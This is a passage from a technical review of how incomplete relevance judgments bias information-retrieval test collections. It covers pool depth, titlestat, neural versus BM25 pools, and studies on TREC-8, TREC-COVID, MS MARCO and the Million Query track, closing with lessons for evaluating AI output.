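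Chris Buckley of Sabir Research submitted one of the runs. His system started from the documents that assessors had marked relevant in the older collection, rather than from the words of the topic as most search systems do. For each topic, it took the 250 most frequent terms in those documents and adjusted their weights until the query separated the old relevant documents from the rest almost perfectly, with a MAP of 0.90. On the new articles, the same queries reached a MAP of only 0.266, slightly above the median run.

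Buckley's run put 2,750 documents into the pool, 55 for each topic. About 405 were relevant documents that no other run had contributed, a higher proportion than for any earlier run in TREC's main collections. This was odd, because runs with many unique relevant documents had usually either been among the best or used a person to remove bad results. Buckley's run was average, and nobody had looked at the new articles while making it.

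Removing the unique documents lowered the MAP of Buckley's run from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss that Soboroff gives as 23 percent. The next largest loss was 12 percent, for a manual run from the University of Maryland that had the highest score of all. No other run lost more than 8 percent. If Buckley had submitted the same run a year later, researchers would have mistaken a middling system for a poor one.

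The unique documents came from most of the topics, so a few strange topics could not explain them. Buckley and several NIST researchers, including Soboroff and Voorhees, then compared the relevant documents in the two collections and found that their vocabulary differed. To measure the difference, they devised *titlestat*, roughly the share of documents that contain an average word from the topic's title. For example, if the topic "sick building syndrome" has four relevant documents, of which three contain "sick", all four contain "building" and two contain "syndrome", titlestat is (0.75 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.75. They then averaged titlestat over all topics.

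| Set of documents | Titlestat |
|---|---|
| Relevant documents, older collection | 0.588 |
| Relevant documents, AQUAINT | 0.719 |
| Unique relevant documents from Buckley's run | 0.530 |

Both collections used the same 50 topics, and titlestat was higher on AQUAINT for 48 of them. The most likely explanation is that AQUAINT, like the older collection, had many relevant documents with few of the topic's title words, but assessors never saw most of them.

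Search systems rank documents containing the topic's words first, and a larger collection has more of these. Voorhees (2020), in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, describes how early pools were deep enough to get past the many relevant documents that match the topic's words. Suppose 60 documents in a small collection match a title well. A pool 100 deep also reaches documents that discuss the subject in other words. If the collection doubles in size, about 120 documents match, and a pool 55 deep ends before the matching documents run out. On AQUAINT, where the collection had doubled and the pool depth had halved, the contributing systems were still returning documents rich in title words at rank 55. Many of these were still relevant, but they left little room in the pool for other documents.

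The comparison of the two collections is not conclusive by itself, since they also differed in their assessors and partly in their types of document. Document type can matter a lot. TREC-8 used one set of topics on both news articles and web pages, and titlestat for the relevant documents was 0.688 on the news and 0.850 on the web pages. Yet when the researchers built a run for the web pages the way Buckley had built his, and had an assessor judge its top 15 unjudged documents for each topic, they found less than one new relevant document per topic. The 405 documents themselves are better evidence of bias on AQUAINT, because they were relevant and contained relatively few title words, and 49 other runs had failed to bring them into the pool.

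Zero-filling biases comparisons between an outsider and a contributor against the outsider. If the outsider wins anyway, the win is probably real. But a good new method may show no improvement, leading its inventors to give it up.

### Documents that every contributor missed

The AQUAINT researchers discovered the problem only because one unusual run, Buckley's, had contributed to the pool. Without it, the 405 documents would have stayed unjudged. The largest loss in the test would then have been about 12 percent, and a manual run would have had that loss, as on TREC-8.

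Something similar probably happened with the *terabyte* collections of 2004 and 2005, which had about 25 million web documents. Most contributing runs used only the topic's title as the query. NIST had expected pooling to fail at this size, but the strict test on the 2005 collection gave an average loss of 3.9 percent and a maximum of 17.7 percent, and MAP and bpref ranked the systems almost identically. However, titlestat for the relevant documents was about 0.9, and documents at rank 1,000 still contained most of the title words, so a pool 100 deep could not get past them. The evidence of bias is circumstantial, since no submitted run was different enough to expose it.

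The test compares the judgments from all contributors with the judgments from all but one. But a later user needs to know how the judgments from all contributors differ from a complete set. The test can't count the relevant documents that every contributor missed, because they are absent from both sets it compares.

The result looks even better when the contributing systems are similar. Suppose ten teams submit near copies of one system. All ten contribute the same relevant documents, so removing one team's contribution takes none of them out of the pool, and the measured loss is zero. A different kind of system could then return ten excellent documents and score zero because nobody had judged them. A small loss is therefore less reassuring when the contributors are less varied. A large loss is a more dependable warning, except for systems that score close to zero. A fall in MAP from 0.002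 to 0.001 is a loss of half, but we can learn little from it about future systems.

Averages can also hide the one run that resembles a future system. Voorhees therefore reports the largest number of places that a removed team's run drops, along with Kendall's tau between the two rankings of all systems. Tau can be high even when one run drops many places. In a separate test of fairness, Voorhees built a small judgment set, averaging 300 judgments per topic, with a method that favours runs that have already yielded many relevant documents. For P@10, the resulting ranking of runs had a tau of 0.94 with the ranking from the full collection, but the largest drop was 11 places.

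Some newer ways of choosing documents leave the test without a clear set of documents to delete. HiCAL, a system from the University of Waterloo, learns from the judgments so far and proposes the document most likely to be relevant as the next one to judge. An assessor may therefore judge a document that no team put in the pool, so "unique to one team" no longer has a clear meaning. An evaluator can instead rerun the whole process without a team, and Voorhees reports that HiCAL then recovered the documents that the missing team would have supplied. Of 5,760 such reruns, only one gave a tau below 0.92. This is good evidence that HiCAL depends little on any single team. It can't rule out that HiCAL itself tends to overlook some kind of document, and Voorhees says that nobody knows how to prove a judgment set unbiased.

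### Removing a whole kind of system

Removing one team leaves similar teams in the pool, so a harder test is to remove every system of one kind. This is closer to what happens when a new technology arrives. Most search collections date from before *neural* systems, which use deep learning to compare the meaning of a query and a document. Traditional systems mostly match words, often with a formula called BM25 that scores a document by the query words it contains. If neural systems find relevant documents that word matching misses, they may score too low on the old collections, as Buckley's run would have without its own judgments.

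Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, used data from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning Track to simulate pools built from only one kind of system. The track had 43 judged queries and two tasks, document retrieval and passage retrieval. Its pools took the top ten results from both traditional and neural systems, so the researchers could see what such a pool would have missed. The document task had 11 traditional and 27 neural runs.

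The researchers drew about half of the traditional runs at random and pooled their top ten results. They kept all runs from one team on the same side of the split, so that no test system came from a team with runs in the pool. They used this smaller set of judgments to score the remaining traditional runs and all the neural ones, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from the full judgments. They repeated this with ten random splits and averaged tau. Then they did the same with pools from half of the neural runs.

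| Task and source of the pool | Tau among traditional systems | Tau among neural systems | Tau among all test systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, traditional pool | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Documents, neural pool | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Passages, traditional pool | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Passages, neural pool | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

These figures are for nDCG over the top ten results. With traditional pools, rankings of neural systems were poor, as were rankings that mixed neural and traditional systems. In Yilmaz and colleagues' plots for sample pools, neural systems tend to score too low, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that a neural system was worse than a traditional one. On the full judgments, the ten best systems in each task were all neural.

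The damage was greater for *mean reciprocal rank*, which scores each query by the rank of its first relevant result (1 for rank 1, 1/2 for rank 2, and so on). Over all test systems, traditional pools gave a tau of −0.19 for documents and 0 for passages, so the resulting rankings were useless. A single missing judgment can greatly lower a system's score for a query. If the system puts a relevant but unjudged document first and a judged relevant one fourth, its score falls from 1 to 0.25.

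Part of the gap between the two kinds of pool probably comes from their size. The neural pools contained more judgments because each drew on 13 or 14 runs (half of 27), compared with five or six (half of 11) for the traditional pools. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that the number and variety of runs may have affected the results. Size can't explain why the same traditional pools ranked traditional systems better than neural ones, but the tau values for traditional systems are fairly noisy because only five or six were left to rank.

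The experiment also concerns very shallow pools. At shallow depths, the neural runs together found more relevant documents than the traditional ones. In the document task, the traditional runs overtook them at greater depths, so a deep traditional pool might have been adequate for evaluating neural systems. In the passage task, the neural runs stayed ahead through rank 100. The results are a good reason to distrust shallow pools from before neural search, but they don't establish whether to distrust a collection like TREC-8.

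### Correcting the score of a removed system

Researchers can also use these experiments to test remedies, by comparing each remedy's score with the score from the full judgments. For example, suppose a run's top five results are relevant, nonrelevant, relevant, nonrelevant and relevant, and the topic has no other relevant documents. The run's average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3, or 0.76. If only this run contributed the documents at ranks 2, 3 and 4, removing its contribution deletes those three judgments. Zero-filling treats the three documents as nonrelevant, which gives a score of (1 + 2/5)/2, or 0.70. A condensed list drops them, so the two remaining relevant documents move to ranks 1 and 2 and the score is 1.00.

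The example is typical of real collections, where zero-filling tends to underrate a removed system and condensed lists tend to overrate it. When Sakai replaced random gaps with realistic ones, the condensed versions of average precision, nDCG and Q-measure (a variant of average precision for graded relevance) lost their consistent advantage. The condensed versions of average precision and Q-measure still generally did better than rank-biased precision, with or without condensing.

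Condensed lists were nonetheless more reliable than the ordinary measures for comparing new systems with contributors in a team-removal experiment on a Chinese web collection with pools only 20 deep. They could fail when the new systems were much weaker than the contributors, probably because a weak system's unjudged results are mostly bad and deleting them hides this.

Another remedy is to keep the ordinary score and add back what the system has probably lost. The easy way to estimate that loss is to remove each contributing system in turn and take the average drop in score. This assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which Webber and Park (2009) call problematic in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*. Buckley's run, for example, lost 23 percent when no other AQUAINT run lost more than 12, so a correction based on the other runs would have restored at most about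 half of its loss.

Webber and Park propose measuring the new system's own loss instead. Assessors fully judge all systems, old and new, on a common set of topics. Suppose the new system scores 0.30 on those topics with its own documents judged, and 0.26 when the evaluator deletes the judgments that only this system contributed. Its loss is 0.04, which the evaluator adds to its score on the older topics, so a score of 0.25 becomes 0.29. In their resampling experiments on TREC collections, this adjustment markedly reduced the error.

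The adjustment no longer depends on the new system resembling the old ones, but it does depend on the system losing about as much on the older topics as on the common ones. This assumption is safer when there are many common topics and the older pools were equally deep. Zobel found that losses differ widely from topic to topic, so a few common topics could give a poor estimate. Assessors also have to judge the common topics again for each new system that returns unjudged documents.

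## Studies that judged what newer search systems returned

Removal experiments can only use documents that the original systems returned. A more direct test is to run newer systems on an old collection, judge the documents they return that nobody had judged, and see how much the scores change. When researchers did this, the new judgments changed almost nothing on TREC-8 but changed which system scored highest on TREC-COVID.

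### Neural systems on TREC-8

Voorhees and colleagues tested TREC-8 with five new runs more than twenty years after NIST built it. Two relied on word matching. One used plain BM25, and the other used BM25 with RM3, which adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. The other three were neural. monoBERT reorders the documents that BM25 finds. TCT-ColBERT is a *dense retrieval* model, which turns queries and passages into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, so a passage can match a query without sharing any of its words. uniCOIL still matches words but learns how much weight to give each one.

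The researchers pooled the top 50 documents from these runs and from 52 of the 58 original runs that had not contributed to the first pools. They left out the other six runs because those were very weak. The assessors from 1999 were no longer available, so new assessors read the old judgments to see how their predecessors had interpreted each topic. The new assessors did not know which system had returned which document. Only 158 of the 3,842 documents they judged were relevant, about 4 percent, and 18 of the 50 topics gained no relevant documents.

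Voorhees and colleagues then ranked all 134 runs twice, once with the old judgments and once with the old and new judgments combined. Tau between the two rankings was 0.993 for MAP and 0.999 for P@10.

| Run | MAP, old judgments | Rank | MAP, old and new judgments | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best manual run | 0.469 | 1 | 0.459 | 1 |
| Best automatic run | 0.330 | 11 | 0.326 | 11 |
| BM25 with RM3 | 0.275 | 50 | 0.272 | 50 |
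| monoBERT | 0.273 | 52 | 0.272 | 51 |
| BM25 | 0.252 | 76 | 0.250 | 74 |
| uniCOIL | 0.234 | 85 | 0.233 | 84 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.221 | 96 | 0.220 | 96 |

The scores fell slightly because each new relevant document raises R, the divisor in average precision, for every run. No run returned more than 23 of the 158, or less than one for every two topics. The largest change in ranking was on a topic with 28 known relevant documents, where assessors found four more. monoBERT rose 53 places on that topic, though its average precision rose only from 0.002 to 0.019. Most automatic runs scored so low on this topic that a tiny gain was enough to overtake many of them.

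The study's main weakness is its neural runs. All three models were trained on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of web queries and passages, and the researchers applied them to 1990s news articles and government documents without adapting them. They ran each model once, with no tuning. TCT-ColBERT and uniCOIL did worse than plain BM25, and monoBERT only matched RM3, which is over a decade old. Other researchers had reported much better neural results on the same documents. A well-adapted dense model might therefore have found more relevant documents that nobody had judged.

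Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to change the result. They argue that TREC-8 would score a system unfairly only if the system found many unknown relevant documents and ranked them above most of the known ones, on enough topics to affect the average. TREC's topic writers had also run trial searches to avoid topics with very many relevant documents. The argument is convincing for TREC-8 but doesn't hold for every collection, as Buckley's run on AQUAINT showed.

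They also checked whether neural systems could have replaced the people who helped to produce the manual runs. Of the 4,728 relevant documents, they deleted the 1,131 that only manual runs had contributed. They then added new pools made up of the top 100 documents from each of the five new runs and each automatic run that had not contributed before. These pools recovered fewer than 100 of the deleted documents. TCT-ColBERT found 50 and BM25 with RM3 found two, so the dense model found documents that word matching missed, but far fewer than people had.

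Tau for MAP was still 0.98 with about a fifth of the known relevant documents missing. The manual runs were good enough to stay ahead on the documents they shared with other runs, and the automatic runs had not returned the missing documents in their top 100. A new system that searched as well as the people behind the manual runs would have lost much more, but tau over 134 runs would barely have changed.

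### Dense retrieval on TREC-COVID

TREC-COVID has 66,336 judgments for 171,332 documents and 50 topics, which covers about 0.8 percent of all possible topic-document pairs, more than twice the share in TREC-8. Assessors worked in several rounds, each with shallow pools but many varied runs. Voorhees calls it an excellent collection by every diagnostic test available. But when Nandan Thakur and colleagues later tested dense retrieval models on it, 17 to 41 percent of the top ten results from three of the models had not been judged.

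Thakur and colleagues obtained the missing judgments, and Fröbe and colleagues used them to check several ways of handling the gaps. They compared the three models with the best run from the first round of TREC-COVID, because its developers also had no training data from the collection. The scores are nDCG over the top ten results.

| System | Unjudged | Zero-filled | Condensed | Bootstrap estimate | All judged |
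|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.555 |
| Best first-round run | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Zero-filling ranks ANCE below the first-round run, although ANCE was better. It also shrinks ColBERT's lead from 0.055 to 0.001. Condensing ranks TAS-B above the first-round run, although TAS-B was much worse.

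Neither rule worked because the unjudged results were worth something, but much less than the judged ones. Zero-filling counts them as worthless, and condensing in effect assumes they are as good as the judged ones. Judging the missing 22 percent of ANCE's results added 0.083 to its score, and dividing that gain by the share that had been unjudged gives about 0.37. The same calculation gives about 0.18 for TAS-B, while the judged results of both systems come out above 0.8. These figures are rough because nDCG gives more weight to higher ranks. ANCE's unjudged results were also about twice as good as TAS-B's, so no single correction would have suited both.

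### How the bootstrap estimate fared

The bootstrap estimates in the table come from Fröbe and colleagues' method, which gives unjudged documents randomly drawn grades. The version used here draws from the average of the system's own grade frequencies and the pool's. They usually repeat the draws 1,000 times for each topic and take the most frequent score as the estimate. The method takes each drawn grade from a judged document that the system did not return and moves it to the unjudged document. This keeps the best possible ranking, and so the divisor of nDCG, unchanged. If no such document with the drawn grade is left, the method takes the next lower grade available.

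On TREC-COVID, the estimates correctly ranked each of the three models above or below the first-round run, and were within 0.012 of the true score for ANCE and ColBERT. For TAS-B the estimate was 0.078 too high. Fröbe and colleagues write that bootstrapping gave the best estimates in all cases, but zero-filling was slightly closer for TAS-B, with an error of 0.074.

The method was least accurate on topics where 25 to 50 percent of TAS-B's top ten were unjudged. TAS-B's zero-filled score on those topics, 0.597, was correct, while the bootstrap estimate was 0.847. TAS-B's judged results there were very good, so the method wrongly predicted that the unjudged ones would be fairly good too.

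Fröbe and colleagues also removed one team at a time from three other collections and measured how well each method recovered the original ranking of systems.

| Collection | Relevant share of newly unjudged documents | Tau, zero-filling | Tau, condensed | Tau, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 4% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| ClueWeb09 | 20% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| ClueWeb12 | 33% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

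Zero-filling did worse when more of the unjudged documents were relevant, as expected from the arithmetic. Bootstrapping did best on two of the collections but clearly worse than zero-filling on ClueWeb09. Its typical error in the scores themselves was the smallest on all three collections, though by only 0.002 on Robust04 and ClueWeb09.

The spread of bootstrapped scores may be more useful than the single estimate. The range from the zero-filled score to the 95th percentile of the draws is 0.652 to 0.804 for ANCE and 0.481 to 0.729 for TAS-B. Both ranges include the comparison score of 0.679, so a careful researcher would not have declared a winner in either comparison until someone judged the missing documents.

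### When relevant documents exceed the budget

TREC's 2021 Deep Learning Track had problems even before anyone used it to score outside systems. Its organisers had moved to a much larger version of MS MARCO. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of documents grew from 3.2 million to 11.9 million and the number of passages from 8.8 million to 138 million, while the judging budget stayed about the same.

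NIST judged the top ten results of the submitted runs. A program then learned from those judgments and proposed more documents to judge, until it found few new relevant ones or the budget ran out. This method had produced acceptable collections in 2019 and 2020. Voorhees reports that in 2021 more than half of the judged documents were relevant on 40 of the 57 document topics, after an average of 229 judgments per topic. For comparison, the organisers of the 2019 track had excluded any topic on which over 60 percent of the judged documents were relevant, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020). Assessors made another 9,255 judgments in December 2021, and the relevant share rose on some topics, a sign that many relevant documents were still unjudged.

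Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too many Relevants*, concluded that the collection was not reusable and that measures based on recall were unreliable even for the systems that contributed results to it. If a topic has 500 relevant documents and assessors found only 150, average precision divides by 150 and treats the other 350 as irrelevant, so every system's score depends on which 150 the assessors found.

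P@10 doesn't have this problem for contributing systems, but it no longer distinguished between them, because relevant documents were so plentiful that many systems filled their top ten with them and got the maximum score. In the document task, one run put a relevant document first for every query, and even the plain BM25 baseline had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.84.

The usual quality checks failed for the same reason. The leave-out-uniques test, for example, depends on changes in scores. If most systems are near the maximum on one measure and the other measures are already unreliable, the size of the change is a poor guide to how many relevant documents are missing. One participating team found a warning sign that does not depend on scores. The share of judged documents that were relevant fell much more slowly with rank than it had the year before.

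*Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers changed the process for the next round. NIST judged only passages, and only one from each group of near-duplicates. It also dropped queries with too many relevant passages, for instance when at least half of the first 100 judged were relevant. The test used 76 of the 229 candidate queries. The organisers were more confident that others could reuse this collection. The best neural run beat the best traditional one by 125 percent on passages, compared with 36 percent in 2021, though the organisers suspect that harder queries explain part of the wider gap. However, the collection leaves out requests that many different passages satisfy.

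### One label per query

MS MARCO has its own relevance labels, which are much sparser than NIST's. Microsoft took real queries from Bing and showed a crowd worker about ten passages for each. The worker wrote an answer and marked the passages used for it. Nobody asked the workers to find every good passage or the best one. Of the 6,980 queries in the public test set for passages, 94 percent have only one labelled passage. A public leaderboard scored systems by mean reciprocal rank on these labels, so every unlabelled passage among the 8.8 million counted as wrong.

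Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, tested whether the labels were still good enough to measure progress. For every query, they compared the labelled passage with the top passage from a neural system that had fallen to 30th place on the leaderboard. The two were the same for 1,868 queries. For the other 5,112, crowd workers saw both passages side by side and chose the one that better answered the question. The workers preferred the system's passage 58.6 percent of the time. A system that always put the labelled passage first would have a perfect score on the leaderboard, but people would more often prefer the results of the system in 30th place.

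The workers' choices were noisy. When the system's top passage was the labelled one, they preferred it to the system's second choice only 66 percent of the time. But random mistakes push preference rates towards 50 percent, so such mistakes can't explain a clear preference for the unlabelled passages.

Arabzadeh and colleagues then collected the top passages of leading systems for 500 queries, added the old labels, and had workers compare every pair. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new label. Tau between the rankings of 16 systems on the old and new labels was 0.65, and the system that came first on the old labels dropped to seventh. A list containing only the old labels scored 0.33, so the old label was the preferred passage for about a third of the queries. The new labels are also incomplete, because they could only come from the old labels and the systems in the pool,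 which left out five of the 16 systems.

Yan, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, collected over 10,000 such comparisons for 50 queries from the 2021 track. The run that scored highest on the MS MARCO labels ranked just below the median on people's preferences. Yan and colleagues suggest that its developers' expertise on MS MARCO may have hurt the run by fitting it to the labels. In support, they replaced each labeled passage with a random one from those that NIST's assessors had graded highest for the query, and repeated this 1,000 times. The best run's mean reciprocal rank was then between 0.12 and 0.22, compared with 0.37 for the leading run on the real labels. Systems tuned on MS MARCO had apparently learned which kind of good passage tends to have a label.

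Craswell and colleagues found that missing judgments gave an advantage to systems that learned where the judgments were. In the 2021 collection, only web pages carried over from the earlier version could have a positive label. These were 22.5 percent of the pages, but some runs filled about 72 percent of their top ten with them. A high share is partly legitimate, since Microsoft had originally gathered the old pages for queries like these. But the runs with the highest shares did best on the MS MARCO labels and not on NIST's judgments. When the organisers removed all new pages from the runs and from NIST's judgments, tau between the system rankings based on MS MARCO labels and those based on NIST's judgments rose from 0.43 to 0.56.

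Yan and colleagues see an advantage in scoring systems only by where they rank the best known passage, because a new unjudged passage then invalidates the score only if it is better than every judged passage. That is much rarer than a new passage being relevant. But the best passage is hard to agree on. When they ran the final round of comparisons twice, the two runs shared a winner on only 22 of the 50 queries.

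### Why the results differ

A pool needs to be deeper when there are more good outputs to find. TREC-8 has about 95 known relevant documents per topic, and its deep, varied pools left few for a new system to find. TREC-COVID has roughly 490 known relevant documents per topic, and its pools were shallow in each round. Despite its many varied contributors, about a quarter of the unjudged documents that the dense models returned were relevant, compared with 4 percent in the TREC-8 study. In the 2021 track, relevant documents were so common that the budget ran out before assessors could find them all. The MS MARCO labels are the extreme case, with one judged passage per query, chosen from a single search engine's results.

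The quality of the new systems probably matters too. The neural models weren't adapted to the collection in either the TREC-8 study or the TREC-COVID one, so lack of adaptation alone can't explain the difference. But ANCE and ColBERT beat the best first-round run on TREC-COVID, while the dense model on TREC-8 lost to BM25. The collections differ in too many ways to tell from these studies how much each factor contributed.

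Open-ended AI output resembles MS MARCO and the 2021 track much more than TREC-8, because a request for advice or an essay has far more good responses than developers can judge. Prompts with one short, checkable answer are closer to TREC-8. For open-ended prompts, stored judgments would cover even less of a new system's output than they did on MS MARCO, because a new policy will almost never reproduce a stored response more than a few words long. The system that Arabzadeh and colleagues tested put the labelled passage first for 27 percent of queries, because it was choosing from the same passages as Bing. Dropping queries with too many good results made the 2022 track easier to reuse, but the same rule would remove most open-ended prompts from an AI benchmark.

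## How many outputs to judge and which systems to take them from

With a fixed budget, evaluators must choose between judging more documents per topic, covering more topics and drawing on more systems. In large experiments, search researchers found that a few dozen judgments per topic are enough to rank the systems that contributed to the pool. But when organisers used so few judgments to score teams that had not contributed, comparisons between those teams were unreliable.

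### Pool depth and the choice of measure

Lu and colleagues compared a collection of news articles with two collections of web pages, ClueWeb09 and ClueWeb10. They cut the news collection's pools from TREC's original depth of 100 to 10, which made them shallower than the pools of either web collection. They then applied the strict leave-out-uniques test, which removes one group of related runs at a time. The table gives the average loss in score.

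| Measure | News, depth 10 | ClueWeb09, depth 12 | ClueWeb10, depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 4.4% | 48.8% | 42.7% |
| nDCG | 3.3% | 41.8% | 35.0% |
| RBP, b = 0.95 | 4.1% | 44.1% | 37.4% |
| RBP, b = 0.8 | 3.1% | 40.5% | 30.9% |

The news collection had by far the smallest losses despite its shallow pools, probably because assessors of the web collections were still finding relevant pages quickly when they stopped. On both web collections, more than a quarter of the documents that entered the pool between depths 4 and 10 were relevant. Lu and colleagues think that about a fifth of the unjudged documents in the runs' top 50 could be relevant too, which would double the number of known relevant documents. The news collection probably also benefited from having more contributing runs (42, compared with 32 and 21). So no single depth is safe for every collection, and the share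 of relevant documents at the bottom of the pool is a better guide than depth.

A measure can also include results ranked below the pool depth. Lu and colleagues cut the ClueWeb10 pools to depth 10 and listed the pairs of systems whose scores on the top ten results differed significantly. They then scored the top 1,000 results with zero-filling and checked which differences remained significant. The share was 78 percent with average precision, 72 percent with Q-measure and 98 percent with RBP (b = 0.8). Nearly 7 percent of the Q-measure differences changed direction. Fewer differences remained significant with condensed lists. When the researchers scored the top 400 results with average precision, the share was 78 percent without condensing and only 45 percent with it.

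RBP is stable here because its weights fall quickly. With b at 0.8, the ranks below 20 together carry about 1 percent of the weight, but with b at 0.95 they carry 36 percent. On ClueWeb10's full pools, unjudged documents could raise the average score from 0.332 to at most 0.337 with b at 0.8, and from 0.266 to at most 0.455 with b at 0.95. But a measure that concentrates on the top ranks is stable only for contributing systems, because assessors have judged their top results. A new system can have an unjudged document at rank 1, which is why RBP with b at 0.8 still lost 31 to 41 percent on the web collections in the removal test.

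Having many contributing systems doesn't fully make up for few judgments either. In the first round of TREC-COVID, 56 teams submitted 143 runs, and assessors made about 8,500 judgments on 30 topics. Voorhees rescored these runs after the second round had brought the total to about 20,000 judgments. Tau between the old and new rankings was 0.95 for both MAP and P@5, but one run dropped 19 places on MAP and one dropped 33 on P@5. Some runs must therefore have had unjudged documents even in their top five.

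### Many topics or many judgments per topic

TREC's Million Query track ran from 2007 to 2009 to test whether it is better to judge many topics shallowly or a few thoroughly. *Million Query Track 2007 Overview*, by Allan, Carterette and colleagues, describes the first year. Research groups ran 10,000 queries from a web search engine on 25 million US government web pages. Assessors chose queries from this set, wrote down what the searcher probably wanted, and usually judged about 40 documents per query. They covered 1,755 queries, compared with 50 topics in a typical track.

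The organisers used two methods to choose which documents to judge. *Minimal Test Collections* (MTC) picks the document whose judgment is likely to help most in showing which systems are better. For example, judging a document that only one of two systems returns can show much more about the difference between them than judging one that both rank first. *statAP* samples documents at random with known probabilities.

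In *Evaluation Over Thousands of Queries*, Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues looked for the combination of queries and judgments per query that would take assessors the least time. Assessors needed about five minutes to write up a topic and 14 minutes to judge 40 documents, so a topic with j judgments takes about 5 + 0.35j minutes. They then estimated how many queries MTC needs to rank the 24 runs with a tau of 0.9 against its own ranking from 1,000 queries with 40 judgments each.

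| Judgments per query | Queries needed | Assessor hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 85 |
| 20 | 250 | 50 |
| 40 | 200 | 63 |

The hours come from Carterette and colleagues' formula, although the 44 hours they give for 20 judgments doesn't match it. With ten judgments per query, assessors spend more time writing topics than judging documents. With 40, the extra judgments on each query reduce the number of queries needed by only 50.

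The next year's track tested the split more directly. In *If I Had a Million Queries*, Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues gave each of 784 queries a target of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 judgments, with roughly equal total effort at each level. They recommend 30 to 60 judgments for each of about 100 queries, and estimate that about 15 hours of work produces a ranking of systems that has a tau of 0.9 with the ranking from all the queries. Very shallow judging wasted many queries, because assessors found no relevant document for about a third of those with a target of 8 or 16, compared with an eighth of the rest.

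Allan and colleagues calculated how much extra queries help. With MTC, real differences between systems account for about 29 percent of the variation in average precision on a single query. The other 71 percent comes mainly from some queries being harder than others and from particular systems doing well on particular queries. Averaging over N queries divides that part by N, so the share that reflects differences between systems is

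$$\frac{29}{29 + 71/N}$$

This is 95 percent for 50 queries and 99.7 percent for 841, so the first 50 queries provide most of the benefit. The formula also counts any constant error as a real difference. If missing judgments lower a system's score by 0.05 on every query, the formula treats that 0.05 as part of the system's quality.

### Shallow judgments and outside teams

One run from the University of Melbourne probably had an error of this kind. In the first year, assessors had judged an average of only 8 of its top 100 documents per query, compared with about 20 for most runs. Yet Allan and colleagues found that its judged documents included a higher share of relevant ones than any other run's. It had also been sparsely judged on 149 queries that earlier TREC tracks had covered in depth. Carterette and colleagues therefore collected 533 more judgments on top-ranked documents from the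 sparsely judged runs. The Melbourne run gained 58 relevant documents, while the runs from two other groups gained 11 between them. The Melbourne run rose only one place, but Carterette and colleagues thought its score was probably still too low.

The 2009 track tested reuse with a better design. In *Million Query Track 2009 Overview*, Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues describe 35 runs from eight teams on 50 million web pages. For each query in the test, they ignored three teams' results when choosing 32 documents to judge. They rotated the three teams from query to query, so every team contributed to the choice for some queries and was left out for others. They could then compare a team's scores on the two sets of queries while still using its results to help build the collection.

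The rankings under the two conditions had a tau of only 0.76 with statAP and 0.84 with MTC. Between runs from different teams, 390 differences were significant on queries to which the teams had contributed, but 133 of these were not significant on queries to which they had not contributed. Carterette and colleagues had expected about 85 to lose significance from the change of queries alone. They concluded that the judgments were not reusable for comparing new systems from different teams.

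They found no such evidence against comparing runs from the same outside team. This makes sense if missing judgments lower those runs' scores by about the same amount, so that the errors cancel. For language models, this suggests that old judgments may be safer for choosing between two versions of a new policy than for deciding whether either version beats an older policy.

### Spending a fixed budget on the most promising documents

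Even with a fixed number of judgments per topic, the evaluator must choose which documents to judge. *Fixed-Cost Pooling Strategies* (Lipani, Losada and colleagues, 2021) compared 22 ways of choosing them on nine TREC collections. These included traditional pooling, bandit methods, and methods that treat systems as voters, merge the systems' rankings, or use evaluation measures. The choice of method significantly affected how much judging an unbiased collection required.

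In a smaller comparison of seven strategies, *Fixed-cost Pooling Strategies based on IR Evaluation Measures* (Lipani, Palotti and colleagues, 2017) found that adaptive strategies, which use the judgments so far to choose the next document, were always the best. Where no adaptive strategy was available, the baseline strategy was good enough for measures that focus on the top ranks, but the other fixed strategies were better for P@100.

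Researchers usually test these strategies by revealing an old collection's judgments one at a time. Like the removal experiments, these tests can't show what a strategy would find outside the old pool.

In *bandit selection*, the evaluator judges the next document from the run that looks most likely to supply a relevant one, updates the estimates and chooses again. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, with runs as the machines and relevant documents as the payouts. *Cost-effective construction of Information Retrieval test collections* (Losada, Parapar and Barreiro, 2018) describes this approach, which NIST used in 2017.

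Suppose assessors have judged ten documents from each of two runs, and nine of run A's documents and five of run B's are relevant. A rule that always picks the run with the higher success rate will take the next document from A. If the two runs have no documents in common, A must supply nine nonrelevant documents in a row before its rate (9/19) falls below B's (5/10). This rule finds relevant documents quickly, but it may use up the judging budget on A's lower ranks before anyone judges the rest of B's top results.

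Voorhees (2018), in *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques*, describes how NIST used the method to build a collection with 1.8 million news articles, 50 topics and 30,030 judgments. NIST set aside part of the budget so that assessors could learn each topic first. The collection was still less reusable than NIST had hoped. Only one team had returned a large share of the known relevant documents. On 21 topics, more than a third of the judged documents were relevant, a sign that many other relevant documents remained unjudged.

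In the fairness test with an average of 300 judgments per topic, Voorhees compared how well bandit selection and a random sample of the same size reproduced the full collection's ranking of runs.

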